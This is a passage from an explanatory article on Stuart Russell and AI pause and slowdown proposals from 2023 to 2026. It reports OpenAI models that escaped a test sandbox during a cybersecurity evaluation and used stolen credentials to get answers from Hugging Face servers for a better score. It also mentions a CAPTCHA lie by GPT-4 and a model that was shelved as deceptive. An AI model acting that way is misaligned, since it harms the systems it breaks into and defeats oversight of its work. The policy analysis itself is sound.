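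The letter's effect on the hearings and the British summit is harder to separate from the effects of other events, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified beside Altman at a Senate hearing on 16 May, but senators had plenty of other reasons to hold one. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and Hinton had left Google at the beginning of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and announced the summit two weeks later. By then, hundreds of researchers and executives had also signed the statement on extinction risk.

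Polls have a similar problem. When YouGov asked American adults in early April 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 69% supported it. YouGov began the question by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, so the answers partly measure trust in those leaders. In July, a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Neither pollster had asked the same question before the letter, so there is no baseline for measuring a change.

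Tegmark still wanted a pause in September, but he now expected it to follow from safety standards. The letter's signatories had asked for a pause so that people could write those standards. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that "agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause", because developers would have to wait until their models met them. This position is easier to defend than a fixed six-month pause, and it brought him very close to what Russell had proposed in his *Guardian* article at the beginning of April.

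In March 2024, Anthony Aguirre, the FLI officer who had confirmed the forged signatures, looked back on the letter. He welcomed the US executive order on AI, the British summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Much of the conversation that Russell had hoped for had therefore taken place, but there had been almost no restraint. Aguirre observed that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned.

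### Russell's demands in 2023

Russell signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023. Its signatories wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. As Time reported, they included Hinton and the heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, none of whom had signed the pause letter. An undated guide, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, suggests that the statement was easier to sign because it did not call for any restrictions, though it emphasized extinction more than the letter did.

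Russell was much more specific when he appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate on 25 July, together with Bengio and Amodei. He did not put a pause among the measures he recommended in his opening remarks. He asked for:

- a right for people to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine;
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people;
- a kill switch, to be used if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself;
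- the power to take a system off the market if it breaks the rules, for instance by defaming somebody or helping terrorists to make a biological weapon.

Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House four days earlier, and Russell told the senators that these did not go far enough. He expected researchers to eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments could then require. Until then, he wanted enforceable rules on how AI systems behave.

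These rules are easier to check than the standard in the pause letter. An inspector doesn't have to decide what "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" means to tell whether a program has copied itself to another computer. But most of the rules take effect only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if a machine can evade control.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published another appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, about AI that would greatly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted to prohibit developing such AI until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

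Russell signed it, describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In January 2026 he made a similar point in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, saying that people should not build AGI until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and has broad public acceptance.

His description is a little too mild for a text that uses the word "prohibition". The signatories wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas the approval rules for medicines, which few people would call a ban, let a company develop and test a drug first. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had a system to test. For that, they would need a theory of why the design keeps accepting correction, which Russell's research programme is meant to provide.

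Unlike the pause letter, the statement would let developers train models stronger than the current ones, as long as they fall short of superintelligence. That makes it much less disruptive but also harder to apply. A developer may not know how capable a model will be until training ends. A regulator would therefore have to act on some earlier sign, such as training compute, but the statement does not specify one.

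The second condition, public support, was new. It partly answers the objection by Gebru and her colleagues that a few technologists and academics should not decide the future of AI for everyone else. But the signatories did not explain how anyone would measure public support, or whether one country's public could consent for the rest of the world.

Russell gave a numerical argument for such strict conditions in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He argued that if people accept one nuclear meltdown in 10 million years of operation, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

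That multiple corresponds to a 0.1% chance of extinction. The executives quoted in the same article put the risk of catastrophic harm far higher, at 10% (Pichai), 20% (Musk) and 25% (Amodei). Even the lowest of these is at least 10 million times Russell's limit. The figures are not strictly comparable, because his nuclear limit is a rate per year, while the executives did not give a period and may have included catastrophes short of extinction. But spreading a 10% risk evenly over 30 years would still leave about 0.3% a year, more than 300,000 times his limit. The main weakness of the comparison is that the executives' estimates are personal guesses, not measurements like the failure rate of a pump.

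Neither Altman nor Amodei signed. Both had acknowledged the danger by signing the extinction statement in 2023, but they did not agree to a rule that could stop their companies.

### Russell in New Delhi and in court

Russell put more of the responsibility on governments in 2026. In February, he told the news agency AFP in New Delhi that the heads of the largest AI companies understood the danger but were caught in an arms race. According to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he called on governments to apply the brakes and said letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a total dereliction of duty.

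On 4 May he made a similar argument under oath. Musk's lawyers had hired him as an expert witness in the lawsuit against OpenAI, and SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* put his fee at $5,000 an hour. He told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very large and growing advantage. He also listed more immediate harms, including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and emotional attachments that draw some chatbot users into psychosis.

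Russell testified more about the industry than about OpenAI. The judge had warned the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety of AI, and Russell was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that his description of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety" could not establish that the company had broken a particular promise. His fee is a reason for some caution about his testimony, but he had described the same race without being paid since 2023. Musk's position was more awkward because, as the judge observed, he was building a company in the same field whose risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

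### The laboratory employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named Hugging Face and Modal Labs as victims. During a cybersecurity test, the models found an unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet, and then used stolen credentials to get at the answers on Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had asked them to do this. They were trying to get a better score, which makes the incident a much better example of Russell's King Midas problem than GPT-4's lie about the CAPTCHA.

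Russell had also wanted a kill switch in 2023 for this kind of event. One probably would not have worked in time, because a switch is of little use to a developer that does not know its model has got out. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

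A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of whom worked at companies that build advanced models. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

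The signatories wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society might need "the option to buy time". But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and there was no means of slowing everyone together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to do so.

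In 2023, critics said a pause was impossible because nobody could verify or enforce it. The employees accepted much of this objection and made it the basis of their request. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He also thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

Two people who had worked closely with Russell were involved. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the papers on the assistance game and the off-switch game, signed as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, a former doctoral student of Dragan and Russell at Berkeley, wrote that countries might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it was prudent to prepare for both.

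Other signatories opposed stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, collected statements from many signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague promised to fight any permanent pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted these disagreements. Both groups could support the request because it was so limited, whereas Vardi had supported the pause letter while rejecting half its text. The signatures are therefore good evidence that these employees wanted the tools, but little evidence of who would want to use them.

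They also come from a small part of the workforce. One count in Mowshowitz's article compares the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Many employees listed on LinkedIn do not build models, and some may not have heard of the letter before it came out. Senior people were much better represented. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves also endorsed the letter. In 2023, the best-known signatories inside a leading laboratory were three research scientists at DeepMind. Musk's company was absent from the new list.

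Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too gentle. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who begin by praising the commutes the bridge could allow. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either a chatbot that breaks into a company or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since fewer important people would have signed a blunter letter.

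Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who signed the statement, replied to the familiar charges of hype and regulatory capture in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signatory he knew was sincere. His account is useful evidence of their motives, but it does not settle who would benefit from the tools.

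The requests of 2023, 2025 and 2026 differ in almost every practical respect:

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing for now |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Left open |
| What ends it | The agreed period runs out | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Left open |
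| Who enforces it | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Not specified | Not specified; the US government is to support an international effort to build the tools |

The employees' letter attracted the most powerful signatories and would have required the least of them. Its main omission is a trigger for a slowdown. Even if the tools existed, governments and companies would still have to decide when to begin, and competitors would then have the same reasons to delay that they had in 2023. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would help, for example that everyone slows down if a model copies itself to outside servers.

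### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported more narrowly in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra, its latest model, but would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing work on a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

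On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to pace the most advanced models. He warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. He also told CBS News that the speed of progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all expressed support by that evening.

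This was a clear change for Altman, who had criticised the pause letter for its lack of technical detail, and for Hassabis, who had refused to sign it. Musk was returning to a position he had taken, at least formally, in 2023. None of them committed his company that day to stopping a particular training run. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was another attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt.

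Sacks's test of sincerity was reasonable, but a company that expects its rivals to continue could fail it and still sincerely want a common rule. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to impose such a rule by law, with a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

Amodei set a limit on how far democracies could slow down by themselves. They could use up the lead of American companies over Chinese ones, he argued, but going further would endanger national security. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the lead is six months, and American developers reduce their progress to a fraction r of its normal speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead then lasts 6/(1 − r) months:

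- if American developers stop completely, 6 months;
- at half speed, 12 months;
- at 80% of normal speed, 30 months.

Working at 80% speed for 30 months would delay American developers by six months, as much as a full six-month stop, because they would make only 24 months of normal progress. Pacing may still be preferable, because researchers can study each new model as it appears. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, slowing American development would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer.

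Amodei conceded that gaining more time than that would require authoritarian governments to take part, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommended taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but not letting it become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. If safety is measured by the size of America's lead, Washington has a reason to increase that lead, for instance by restricting China's access to chips. This could make the eventual agreement harder to reach.

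### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the subscribers regarded the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

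US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. The subscribers need to show that the companies made such an agreement, and similar statements by four executives on the same day are not enough by themselves. If the companies did agree, good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this as a justification for suppressing competition.

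The law treats a joint request to the government much more leniently, which protects the July letter. The pause letter is a more difficult case because FLI asked rival laboratories to jointly and publicly pause training within weeks, and wanted a government moratorium only if they failed to do so. If the laboratories had agreed, customers could have brought the same kind of lawsuit in 2023. A compulsory pause would have avoided this problem, so antitrust law is another reason to doubt that companies could have arranged the pause among themselves.

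### The shelved model and Russell's case for certification

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety and a signatory of the July letter, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The tests had shown that it was deceptive. Russell responded, "I think it's about time" (The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*).

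This was close to what Russell had proposed in April 2023, that a developer should hold back a powerful system until it can show that the system is safe. But OpenAI had chosen the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself, and a competitor with lower standards might have released the same model. The decision also did not stop the company for long, as it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

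Russell wanted governments to take over this decision. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the interview, he criticised the slowdown that Anthropic's leaders had proposed and called for compulsory state certification of models before they go on the market. He again made the comparison with passenger aircraft. His objection fits his earlier position, because slowing development does not require any model to pass a test.

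However, certification before sale would not have prevented the breach that started the debate. Nolan reported that one of the two models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An agency that inspected only products would not have seen it. To cover such models, the agency would also need to license training or internal use, which would bring Russell's demand much closer to the pause letter's.

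In the same interview, Russell said he regretted using the term "value alignment" in 2014 because people had come to think the solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. This follows from his theory, in which the machine stays uncertain and keeps learning. An agency issuing certificates therefore could not demand proof that a model has the right goals, but it could demand evidence that the model accepts correction when it has the wrong ones.

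By November Russell was more worried about models that no agency could withdraw. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year, models with freely available weights might be so powerful that releasing them would be comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and get help making biological weapons. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he suggested building a security lock into chips during manufacture. He also wanted AI systems to put humanity's interests above those of an individual user when they lack information. The original assistance game has only one human, so it would have to be extended to express that rule.

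Meanwhile, some people were still asking for a halt to training, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who called for one at a *New York Times* DealBook event that month (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". That exaggerates the surveillance needed for the largest training runs, but it becomes more accurate as better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Russell's lock would reduce the need to watch everyone who owns a chip, but it would not affect chips already in use. Whoever controlled the lock would also have great power over what other people's computers could do.
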